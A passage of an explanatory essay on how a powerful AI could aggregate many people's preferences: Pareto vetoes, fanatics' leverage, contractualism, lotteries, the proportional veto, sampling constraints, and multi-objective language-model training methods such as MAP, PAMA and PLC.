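Randall's cake example, with its twenty new cakes and nine heretics, shows how this could happen. If the fanatic receives the least he will accept, the division is as follows:

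| Points the fanatic loses per cake (r) | Cakes for the fanatic | Cakes for each heretic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 19.98 | 0.002 |
| Fanatic excluded | 0 | 2.2 |

If the designers exclude only people whom no number of cakes could satisfy, the fanatic with an r of 1,000 remains and takes almost everything. If they exclude everyone with an r above 10, he is excluded too, but the most resentful person who remains can still take more than 18 cakes. Lowering the limit helps the heretics but takes the veto away from more people.

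Cederborg predicts that the result would be worse than extinction for many of the people left out, and only just better than extinction for many who kept their veto. Those left out would be in real danger, because the rule would no longer protect them. His prediction about the others is less convincing. Their veto prevents the AI from leaving them worse off than the baseline, and for most people an ordinary life without superintelligence is much better than extinction. This prediction would be right if the baseline were itself close to a catastrophe.

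He makes a similar prediction about bending the rules until some options nearly pass, because that would also take away Steve's control over the preferences about him without replacing it with SPADI.

Harsanyi's approach avoids some of this by excluding only the hostile part of what Bob wants. Bob would remain a party and could still veto a plan that made him poor or put him in prison.

### Objections that a person could reasonably press

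Contractualist theories base moral rules on agreement. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every set of principles that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Everyone can object, as under a Pareto test, but an objection succeeds only if the alternatives don't place a heavier burden on somebody else.

This matters for the dam in the valley, which would take one point from Mei and give Ines six. Under the Pareto test, Mei can block the dam. But suppose the only alternative is to build nothing and the residents' points are comparable. Ines then has a stronger complaint against building nothing than Mei has against the dam, so Mei can't reasonably reject the dam. If the dam would drown Mei, her complaint would be stronger than anyone else's.

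Scanlon also compared complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. A million people who would each enjoy a slightly better view could not outweigh Mei's life. Comparing complaints this way also protects a minority from a majority that thinks hurting the minority would be "sort of nice".

Most people would consider Dave's complaint against eternal punishment far stronger than Bob's complaint against living under an AI that doesn't punish. In Scanlon's theory, reasonable people look for principles that others could also accept, and Bob isn't doing that. The theory generally allows only objections about how a principle affects particular people, so the temple stones would not count for their own sake. Intef could still object that he would be unable to live by his religion, and Ahmose could make the same objection. Their complaints are equally strong, so a coin toss might be the fairest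 way to choose.

The rule compares complaints with one another rather than with a fixed baseline, so there should always be an option whose strongest complaint is no stronger than any other option's. But unlike the Pareto test, the rule requires somebody to compare the burdens on different people. Somebody also has to decide what is reasonable, and Bob may dispute that decision because he considers his own position reasonable.

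Not all contractualist proposals for AI have this filter. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define a contract as an agreement that leaves each party better off, in expectation, than her best outside option, without deception, manipulation or coercion. This is very close to a Pareto test. They measure an agreement's benefit by multiplying the parties' gains, following Nash, and mention reasonable rejection only as another possible standard. If Bob loses from every agreement, no contract in their main sense is possible. Their definition also has to exclude agreements that hurt people before the formula applies, because if Gregg lost two points and Jeff lost three, the product would be 6, the same as if they had gained those amounts.

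Levine and colleagues want an AI to approximate ideal agreements when it doesn't have the time or information to work them out. It maximises the expected product of gains minus a penalty for the resources its method uses. The most thorough methods involve real negotiations or detailed models of everyone affected. Less demanding methods include filling in unknown facts about people with reasonable guesses, predicting what would happen if everybody followed a certain rule, and applying rules from earlier agreements.

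The methods that take less work could remove Bob's veto without anyone deciding to. An AI that guessed what a typical person wanted would hardly ever guess that she would reject all of its gifts because Dave had gone unpunished. The cost formula might even favour such guesses, since modelling one unusual person in detail takes more work than assuming she is like everyone else.

If an AI used Scanlon's standard openly, Bob would remain a party, and his health, wealth and safety would count as much as anyone's. But he would still think the world had been better off without the AI, so he would have a reason to obstruct the project.

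## Rules that leave some requirements unmet

Even after filtering preferences, there may be no option that passes, as in Intef and Ahmose's dispute over the temple stones. The AI then has to follow whatever instruction its designers wrote for that case. They could tell it to do nothing, to hold a lottery, or to carry out a plan that leaves some people below the baseline.

### Doing nothing

Doing nothing favours anyone who prefers inaction to the available compromises, even though it looks cautious. Yudkowsky suggested a similar default for a CEV that can't make sense of humanity's wishes. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, describe a body of ten that must choose between the status quo, a motion and an amended motion. Six members favour the status quo and four favour the motion, but all ten like the amended motion almost as much as their favourite. If the status quo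 continues whenever the ten fail to agree, the six have a reason to block the amended motion. They would have the same reason if the fallback were a majority vote, because they would win it.

The six really do prefer the status quo, if only slightly, so an AI that read their preferences directly would face the same problem.

### A lottery as the fallback

Heitzig and Simmons propose that each voter fill in two ballots, one naming a compromise and the other her favourite. If everyone names the same compromise, it wins. Otherwise, the winner is the option named on a randomly drawn favourite ballot, as in random dictatorship.

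Suppose each of the ten scores her favourite at 10, the amended motion at 8 and the remaining option at 0. The six then expect 6 points from the lottery and the four expect 4, so all ten would prefer the amended motion.

But with eight billion voters, a single dissenter would trigger the lottery for everyone. Bob would have a reason to dissent, because the lottery gives him at least a tiny chance of having Dave punished. Heitzig and Simmons therefore describe another version for partial agreement. In their example, the ten have a second compromise, the status quo with some compensation, and nine of them prefer both compromises to the lottery. Each of the nine promises to support a compromise if at least 90 per cent of the body does too. The procedure then draws one of the ten ballots, which gives the compensated status quo a 60 per cent chance, the amended motion 30 per cent, and the tenth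 member's favourite 10 per cent. The tenth member keeps a fair share of the chances but can't block the agreement among the others.

In their simulations, the largest group that preferred one compromise to the lottery averaged 58 to 77 per cent of voters when there were three options, and 78 to 100 per cent when there were 24. But the simulated voters only wanted an option close to their own views, and none wanted to hurt anybody.

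If some people do want to hurt others, the lottery gives them the same bargaining power as in PCEV. davidad's restriction can't help, because the list of Pareto improvements is already empty. Heitzig and Simmons mention that a minimum level of support could keep dangerous options out of the lottery. A minimum of 2 per cent would exclude a hell that 1 per cent wanted, but also anything that only one person wanted.

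*Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) recommends considering such lottery-based methods for decisions that a group makes often and that "are not momentous". Choosing what a superintelligence should do is a single, momentous decision. In the paper's experiment, a sizable share of participants preferred a lottery-based method to ordinary voting, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority rule.

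### Fewest people harmed or smallest worst harm

A different approach is to let some people lose and try to limit the damage. Suppose the neighbouring town raises its grants until the valley's reference scores are 7, 8 and 7, then cancels them as soon as the residents switch on the AI. The baseline is now out of reach, like davidad's world without superintelligence, and no project passes. The gains and losses against the baseline are as follows:

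| | Ines | Karl | Mei | People harmed | Worst loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Footbridge | −3 | +1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Dam | +3 | +2 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Orchard | −4 | −2 | +2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Do nothing | −3 | −2 | −2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

If the AI has to harm as few people as possible, it builds the dam, which harms only Mei. If it has to keep the worst loss as small as possible, it builds the clinic, which takes one point from each resident. Comparing total losses doesn't favor either project, since both lose three points. Doing nothing harms everyone and has the largest total loss.

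Counting the people harmed requires no more information than the Pareto test, but it ignores how badly each person is harmed. The AI would build the dam even if the dam drowned Mei. Minimising the worst loss would prevent this, but it requires comparing one person's points with another's. If all of Karl's scores were multiplied by a hundred, he would lose 100 points from the clinic, and the AI would choose the dam or the footbridge instead.

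Designers also have to decide whether to count the people whose constraints are broken or the constraints themselves. Suppose Bob demands that the AI punish a billion heretics, and each heretic demands not to be punished. Leaving the heretics alone breaks one person's constraints, while punishing them breaks a billion people's. But if Bob has a separate constraint for each heretic, either choice breaks a billion constraints. If a second person made the same demands as Bob, leaving the heretics alone would break two billion, so an AI that counts constraints would punish them.

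Engineers often put a price on violations instead. Campi and Garatti (2020), in *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, let a plan break constraints but add a penalty. If ξᵢ is the amount by which the plan breaks constraint i, they minimise

cost of the plan + ρ × (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₙ)

where ρ is the price of each point of violation. *Scen-Opt* (2026), which describes a software toolbox for such problems, notes that a solution always exists as long as the set of possible plans is compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and includes its own edges. In the valley, if a plan's cost is minus its total score, this method builds the dam at any price. The dam and the clinic have the same total loss, and the dam has the higher total score.

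### The proportional veto

The economist Hervé Moulin found a way to give every group some power to block options without ever blocking them all. Under his proportional veto, a group can block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give the exact number. If there are n voters and m options, a group of k voters can strike out

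⌈m × k / n⌉ − 1

options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. A group blocks an option if its strikes can leave only options that all its members prefer to that one. The options that no group can block make up the veto core, and Moulin proved that the core is never empty.

Suppose 60 of 100 people rank three options in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A majority vote selects A, which 40 people rank last. Under the proportional veto, the 40 can block A and the 60 can block C, so B wins.

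Ianovski and Kondratev also give an example with five voters and five options:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | E | B | C | D | A |
| Voter 2 | B | E | C | D | A |
| Voter 3 | D | B | E | C | A |
| Voter 4 | A | C | D | E | B |
| Voter 5 | C | A | D | B | E |

Here one voter can't strike out any options, two voters can strike out one, three can strike out two, and so on. Voters 1 and 2 both rank A last, so together they can block it. Only voter 4 ranks B last, and one voter can't block an option alone. Three voters could block B if they all preferred the same three options to it, but only voters 4 and 5 prefer at least three options to B. Similar checks show that no group can block C, D or E, so the core is B, C, D and E.

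Without voter 5, each remaining voter could strike out one option. Voter 1 could then block A, voter 4 could block B, voters 1 and 2 could block D, and voters 1, 2 and 3 could block C, leaving only E.

Moulin's procedure for choosing from the core helps explain why at least one option always survives. In the five-voter example, each option can start with 26 tokens. Each voter removes 25 tokens, always from the option she likes least among those that still have any. Together the voters remove 125 of the 130 tokens, so five are left, and every option that still has a token is in the core.

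Protecting minorities in this way can make everyone else worse off. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) discusses a model in which people and options are points in space, and people are worse off the farther they are from the chosen option. With m options, people's total distance from an option in the proportional veto core can be up to 2m − 1 times their total distance from the best option, or nine times with five options. Weighting options by their first-choice votes limits this to three times, but gives no weight to a compromise that everyone ranks second. This version could also declare a tie between two options even if everyone preferred one of them. Rossi corrected this by giving every option a small extra weight.

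With eight billion people and 10²⁴ options, each person could strike out about 125 trillion options, or only one in eight billion. The AI may have far more than 125 trillion ways to hurt any one person. A group can be sure of blocking every option that hurts it only if those options make up a smaller share of all options than the group does of the population. Anyone who could split one harmful plan into many slightly different versions would therefore weaken the victims' veto.

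### Measuring the volume of policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts the proportional veto to AI. A policy determines what an AI does in every situation, possibly by chance, so there are infinitely many policies and a share of them can't be found by counting. The paper instead describes each policy by how often the AI would be in each situation and take each action there. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat faces, and the paper measures a share of the policies as a share of the shape's volume.

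Each party in turn cuts off the policies she likes least, removing slightly less than 1/n of the original volume. Some policies remain after all n parties have made their cuts, and the AI chooses the one with the highest total score. Multiplying one party's scores by a hundred would not change which policies she cuts.

Alamdari and colleagues also proved that there is always a policy that every party finds at least as good as about 37 per cent of all policies (the exact limit is 1/e), no matter how many parties there are. The AI can often do better, so they suggest choosing the policy that makes the lowest percentage among the parties as high as possible.

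These two rules can treat a lone dissenter very differently. Suppose the only question is how much of the time the AI punishes Dave. Bob wants as much punishment as possible, and everyone else wants none. Maximising the lowest percentage means punishing Dave half the time, even with eight billion people against Bob. Each person then gets a policy at least as good as half of all policies, and any change would lower somebody's percentage. Under the proportional veto, Bob can veto only one eight-billionth of the policies and the others veto nearly all the rest, so Dave would be punished for about a third of a second in eighty years.

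Alamdari and colleagues compared several rules by simulating an AI that could inspect only one of five warehouses at a time. Five parties each cared about a different warehouse and scored incidents on different scales. The rule that maximised the total score almost ignored one party. Its Gini index, where 0 means complete equality, was 0.44, compared with 0.29 for maximising the lowest score. Maximising the lowest percentage gave 0.02, because that rule doesn't depend on the parties' scales.

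The researchers also considered maximising the number of parties who get a policy above some threshold, which is similar to harming as few people as possible. If each party approves only policies that are better than more than seven-eighths of all policies, finding the best choice is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. If each party accepts anything better than 37 per cent of all policies, some policy satisfies everyone. But this percentage compares a policy with the AI's other possible policies, not with a world without the AI. If most of what a powerful AI could do would be terrible for Dave, a policy better than 37 per cent of the alternatives could still be terrible for him.

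### Checking only a sample of constraints

Engineers who have too many constraints to check can use a random sample. In the scenario approach, as Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) explain in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, they draw N constraints at random, ignore the others, and find the best plan that satisfies the sample. If the constraints are convex and

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

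then, with confidence 1 − β, the plan violates no more than a share ε of all the constraints. Here d is the number of decision variables. In one of their examples, d is 3, ε is 1 per cent and β is one in ten billion, so 5,206 constraints are enough.

The size of the sample doesn't depend on how many constraints there are in total. Suppose each of eight billion people has one constraint, that the plan leave her no worse off than the baseline. With ten decision variables and the same β, the results are:

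| Share that the plan may violate | People who may be worse off | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 6,606 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 66,052 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 66 million |
| One in eight billion | 1 | 528 billion |

The last sample is 66 times as large as humanity, so asking everyone would be easier. The formula also gives large samples if the AI has many independent choices. With a septillion decision variables, even the sample in the first row would have to include about 2 × 10²⁶ constraints.

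The formula also assumes that some plan satisfies the whole sample, a condition that *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) states explicitly. If Bob and Dave were the only people with incompatible demands, a sample of 66,052 would almost certainly miss both, and the AI could find a plan that satisfied everyone sampled. If one person in a thousand refused every plan, the sample would contain about 66 of them, and no plan would satisfy the whole sample.

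The AI could then penalize violations. Campi and Garatti show how to estimate the share of people whom the plan would leave below the baseline. Because the AI has fitted the plan to a sample, the estimate must count both the people in the sample who fall below the baseline and those who end up exactly at it. If a plan harms 60 people in a sample of 66,000 and leaves 6 exactly at the baseline, the estimate is 66 in 66,000, or 8 million people worldwide.

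### A majority that barely cares

Replacing unanimity with a weaker rule can bring back the danger that the Pareto test was meant to prevent. Cederborg's 51 per cent majority, who mildly favour hurting everyone else, would get their way under any rule that meets the Condorcet criterion, which requires choosing an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that allowing lotteries between options would not protect the minority, because the winning lottery would give the majority's favourite with certainty.

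Minimising the number of people harmed can have the same effect. Suppose an AI must either hurt 49 out of 100 people, who would each lose 1,000 points, or leave them alone, in which case the other 51 would each lose a hundredth of a point. The AI would hurt the 49 because that harms fewer people. It would leave them alone if it had to minimise either the worst loss or the total loss.

Whether the proportional veto protects the 49 depends on which options are listed. If the only options are hurting the 49 and leaving them alone, the 51 can strike out one and the 49 can't strike out any, so the AI hurts the 49. If the list has the harmful option and two different ways of leaving the 49 alone, each side can strike out one of the three. The 49 strike out the harmful option, and at least one of the others remains.

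A lottery would restrain the majority, but it would also bring back the fanatics' bargaining power in PCEV.

### One extreme score in a sum

Adding up everyone's scores would account for the strength of their preferences, but the scores first need a common scale. One method rescales each person's scores to the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread across all the options. Cederborg tests this with a man who gives the highest possible score to one option and the lowest to all the others.

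If someone scores one of m options at 1 and the rest at 0, the scores have a standard deviation of √(m − 1)/m. Dividing the scores by this, so that their standard deviation is 1, increases the gap between the favourite and the other options to m/√(m − 1), or approximately √m for large m. After the same scaling, someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half equally has a gap of only 2.

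With 10²⁴ options, the man's gap is a trillion points. Eight billion ordinary people have a combined gap of at most 16 billion, so he gets his favourite even if all of them consider it the worst possible outcome. Cederborg argues that two related ways of rescaling have the same flaw. Cederborg expects such a man to ask for one particular successor AI, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

The same method is fairly harmless when one person uses it to weigh several moral theories, because she usually considers only a few actions. With four options, the extreme gap is about 2.3, hardly more than 2.

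Designers could instead make everyone's scores run from 0 to 1. The man would then have no more influence than anyone else, but maximizing the sum could still mean sacrificing one person. If eight billion people each gained a billionth of a point, their total gain of 8 would outweigh one person's fall from 1 to 0.

### One person against everyone else

Suppose the AI can only hurt Steve or leave him alone. Hurting him costs him 1,000 points, while leaving him alone costs each of the other eight billion people a hundredth of a point. Neither option passes the Pareto test, and Steve's fate depends on the fallback:

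| Rule when nothing passes | What happens to Steve |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | The AI leaves him alone, but he gets none of its benefits. |
| Lottery | The AI hurts him unless the draw picks him, a chance of one in eight billion. |
| Fewest people harmed | The AI hurts him. |
| Smallest worst harm | The AI leaves him alone. |
| Smallest total loss | The AI hurts him, because the others would lose 80 million points in total. |
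| Proportional veto | The AI hurts him. He could prevent this only if fewer than one in eight billion options were harmful to him. |
| Highest minimum percentage | If the AI can divide its time between the two options, it hurts him half the time. |
| Sample of 66,052 people | The sample almost certainly misses him, so the AI hurts him. |
| Sum of scores from 0 to 1 | The AI hurts him. With only two options, every mild preference counts as much as his. |

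Minimising the worst harm protects Steve and still lets the AI do some good for people. But it protects him only if nobody else would lose more than he would. If one fanatic would lose 1,001 points because Steve went unpunished, the AI would have to hurt Steve.

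## Minimum requirements in the training of language models

Developers of language models already face a small version of the problem. They may want a model to be helpful, harmless and concise, but training that improves one of these qualities can make another worse. One solution is to set a minimum average score for each quality, then look for a model that meets all the minimums. The scores usually come from reward models, programs that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers.

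The natural baseline is the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage of training. If each minimum is the reference model's average score on that measure, a new model passes only if it does at least as well on every measure. Each measure then plays the role of a party in the Pareto test.

Unlike davidad's world without superintelligence, this baseline is still available, because developers can always go back to the reference model. At least one model therefore passes, just as doing nothing always passes under Randall's baseline. But developers train a model because they want something better, and they may set higher minimums that no single model can meet all at once.

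### Finding a model that meets every minimum

The Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette (MAP), which Xinran Wang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, lets users set these minimums themselves. It searches for the model that meets them while changing the reference model as little as possible. Staying close to the reference model guards against answers that score well on the reward models but that people don't like, which a model may produce if it moves too far away.

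Suppose a model can answer a risky medical question in three ways, and the reference model uses each a third of the time:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer | 3 | 0 |
| Careful answer | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal | 0 | 3 |
| *Reference model's average* | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The method has four steps:

1. Set a minimum average for each measure, such as 1.75 for both.
2. Measure how far a new model has moved from the reference model. If p(y) is the new model's probability of giving answer y and p₀(y) is the reference model's, the distance is the sum of p(y) × ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over all answers. This is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero if the two models are the same.
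3. Give each measure a weight, λ₁ for helpfulness and λ₂ for harmlessness. For any fixed weights, the best model multiplies each p₀(y) by exp(λ₁ × helpfulness + λ₂ × harmlessness) and rescales the results to add up to 1.
4. Raise the weight of any measure that is below its minimum, lower the weight of any that is above it (but never below zero), and return to step 3.

Mathematicians call this a primal-dual method because it adjusts both the model (the primal variable) and the weights (the dual variables). The example treats both measures alike, so both weights have the same value λ. The careful answer has a total score of 4 and the others have 3, so the new model gives the careful answer with probability

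e^λ / (e^λ + 2)

To average 1.75 on both measures, the model has to be careful half the time, which requires a weight of ln 2, or about 0.69. Higher minimums require larger weights:

| Minimum for both measures | Share of careful answers | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 33% | 0 |
| 1.75 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 2.08 |
| 1.99 | 98% | 4.58 |
| 2 | 100% | no finite weight is enough |
| 2.1 | impossible | grows without limit |

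A minimum of 1.75 for harmlessness still lets the model give the blunt answer a quarter of the time, because the hard constraint applies to the average rather than to each answer.

### When the targets are incompatible

MAP also uses the search for weights to determine whether a set of targets is achievable. If both minimums are 2.1, step 4 keeps raising the weights forever because the averages never rise above 2. No mixture of answers can meet both minimums, since they add up to 4.2 and no answer has a total score above 4. Adding the scores gives them equal weights, and as with Gordan's theorem, a suitable set of weights like this one proves the conflict. Large weights alone don't prove it, since a minimum of 1.99 needs large weights too.

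Someone then has to choose different targets or accept one of the rules that break constraints as little as possible. In the example, lowering both minimums to 2 is enough. Developers can do this without anyone's permission, because a harmlessness score is only a measurement and lowering its target doesn't take away anyone's veto.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, study a more general version. Training maximizes some measures, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, while requiring others to meet minimums. Their proofs assume that some model exceeds every minimum by a margin. If the minimums are the reference model's own scores, this amounts to assuming that a strict Pareto improvement exists. Cederborg denies that one exists for humanity as a whole.

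They also assume that the reference model gives every permitted answer some probability. The formula in step 3 can make a rare answer common, but it can't create an answer that the reference model would never give. A one-in-a-million answer needs a weighted score about 14 points higher than a common answer's to become roughly as likely.

Even when the targets are achievable, the method may not settle on a solution. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which the two sets of variables circle the solution and move slightly farther from it with every step. If the distance grew by half a per cent per step, it would be almost 150 times as large after a thousand steps. In many problems of this kind, the average of the variables' values over all steps still approaches the solution, but developers normally release the model from the last step.

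Their remedy is to predict the next change in the model and the weights and correct each step accordingly. They prove that the last step then approaches the best solution if the method can set every answer's probability freely. With a real neural network, the last step only gets close, and the remaining gap depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

The calculation is simpler if there is only one constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies a single limit on harm when the model produces its answers, so it needs only one weight. At a weight of zero, the method favours answers based on reward alone, and as the weight rises, it favours harmful answers less.

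### Stopping when no further step helps every measure

Instead of setting minimums, developers can keep improving every measure until no small change to the model would improve them all at once. At that point, raising one measure would lower another. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents a method called PAMA that does this.

Earlier methods looked for the shortest weighted average of the directions in which each measure improves. This takes about 10¹² operations at each step for ten measures and a model with ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). PAMA instead uses one number per measure, the advantage, which indicates how much better an answer turned out than expected. Choosing the weights then takes about ten operations, although training the model still takes about as much computation as usual.

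PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero. If an answer's advantages are 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, their smallest weighted average is 0.5. If they are 2 and −1, the −1 becomes 0, and so does the smallest weighted average. When the formula is applied to a single answer, the model therefore learns nothing if that answer is worse than expected on even one measure. This resembles the Pareto test, and as with the coin-toss preferences, fewer answers pass with each added measure. With ten independent measures and an even chance of passing each, the model would learn from only one answer in 1,024.

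He and Maghsudi tested only two measures at a time. They trained the small model GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews, the larger GPT-2 XL to be funny and long-winded, and LLaMA-2, with seven billion parameters, to be harmless and long-winded. In all three tests, PAMA did better than both a fixed weighted sum and an earlier method that tried to balance the measures.

A later independent test was less favourable. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine methods on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. PAMA failed to learn on either of the two small models in the main test, perhaps because too few answers were better than expected on all three measures. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the other eight methods made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training procedure,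 all of these eight except the fixed weighted sum improved all three measures.

Lu and Jiang show that a small training step improves a measure if the answers with high combined scores also tend to score well on that measure. In the medical example, helpfulness and harmlessness both rise at first only if helpfulness has between about 48 and 52 per cent of the total weight. Training on the weighted sum lowers helpfulness below this range and harmlessness above it, even though a Pareto improvement is available.

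The proposed method raises a measure's weight when this connection becomes too weak. On the mathematics problems, its final accuracy was 0.435, compared with 0.358 for the fixed weighted sum, but this was still about 0.10 below its peak during training. A model can fall from its peak and still be better than the reference model, so this drop is not necessarily a Pareto failure.

PAMA's stopping point doesn't guarantee that either. In the medical example, a model that always refuses has the highest possible harmlessness score, and it can't become more helpful without becoming less harmless. But its helpfulness is 0, below the reference model's 1.67.

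### Letting one measure fall for a time

Requiring every step to help every measure can also stop training too early, because a model may have to get worse on one measure before it can improve on all of them. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), which tolerates such losses as long as the other measures gain enough.

PLC adds up the measures' advantages, but first reduces any negative one if the others have a combined surplus S above zero. It multiplies the negative advantage by

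2 / (1 + e^(S/τ))

where τ controls how sharply the method responds to the surplus. With no surplus, the loss counts in full. If S equals τ, it counts a little over half, and if S is three times τ, it counts less than a tenth.

Applied to people, this would be very different from a veto. The valley's dam gives Ines six points, gives Karl four and takes one from Mei. With equal weights, PLC's formula gives a surplus of (6 + 4)/√2, or about 7.1. If τ is 1, Mei's loss counts for less than 0.2 per cent of its real size. The multiplier depends only on what the others gain, so even if Mei lost 1,000 points, her loss would count as less than two, and the total would still favour the dam.

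The leniency is supposed to be temporary. As training approaches a point where the others can gain little more, the surplus shrinks and losses count in full again. Tan and colleagues prove that training settles at such a point under certain assumptions, but acknowledge that the leniency could last a long time if the estimates are noisy or the problem is irregular. Their proof also doesn't guarantee that a measure will recover to the reference model's level.

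In their experiments, PLC did well. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for helpfulness and harmlessness, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the answers:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |
| GAPO (looks for steps that help every measure) | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| RiC (includes reward information in the prompt) | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
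| Rewarded Soups (blends separately trained models) | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |

A model trained on only one measure was slightly more helpful than the PLC model, at 5.79, but less harmless, at 8.47. PLC also had the highest combined score when the researchers added humour as a third measure. These comparisons show that PLC balances a few measures better than other training methods do, but they don't show whether it keeps every measure at least as high as in the reference model.

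Tan and colleagues warn that all such results depend on the quality of the reward models, and that the field has no standard way to check whether a model makes the trade-offs its users asked for.

### From average scores to people's vetoes

The weights would be useful for a Pareto rule because they show which requirements are hardest to meet and can provide a short proof that a set of targets is impossible.

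But a minimum average score doesn't protect each member of a group. Suppose a developer requires an average harmlessness score of 8 across a hundred users. A model that scores 8.1 for ninety-nine users and 0 for the other would pass with an average of 8.02. A Pareto test would need a separate minimum for each user, so a test covering eight billion people would need eight billion minimums instead of two or three.

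Developers also choose the measures, so they know them all before training begins. Nobody designing a Pareto rule would think to include a measure for the correct use of Intef's temple stones. Developers can lower a helpfulness target that proves inconvenient, but designers can't lower Intef's minimum if his veto counts. PLC's temporary losses would also be a problem, because a person may care about the whole course of events and not only how it ends.

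Collecting more comparisons would not reveal every objection, because reward models learn from people's choices between two AI-written answers. Bob could compare thousands of answers and consistently prefer the ones that condemn heretics, but none of his choices would show that he would rather have no AI at all.
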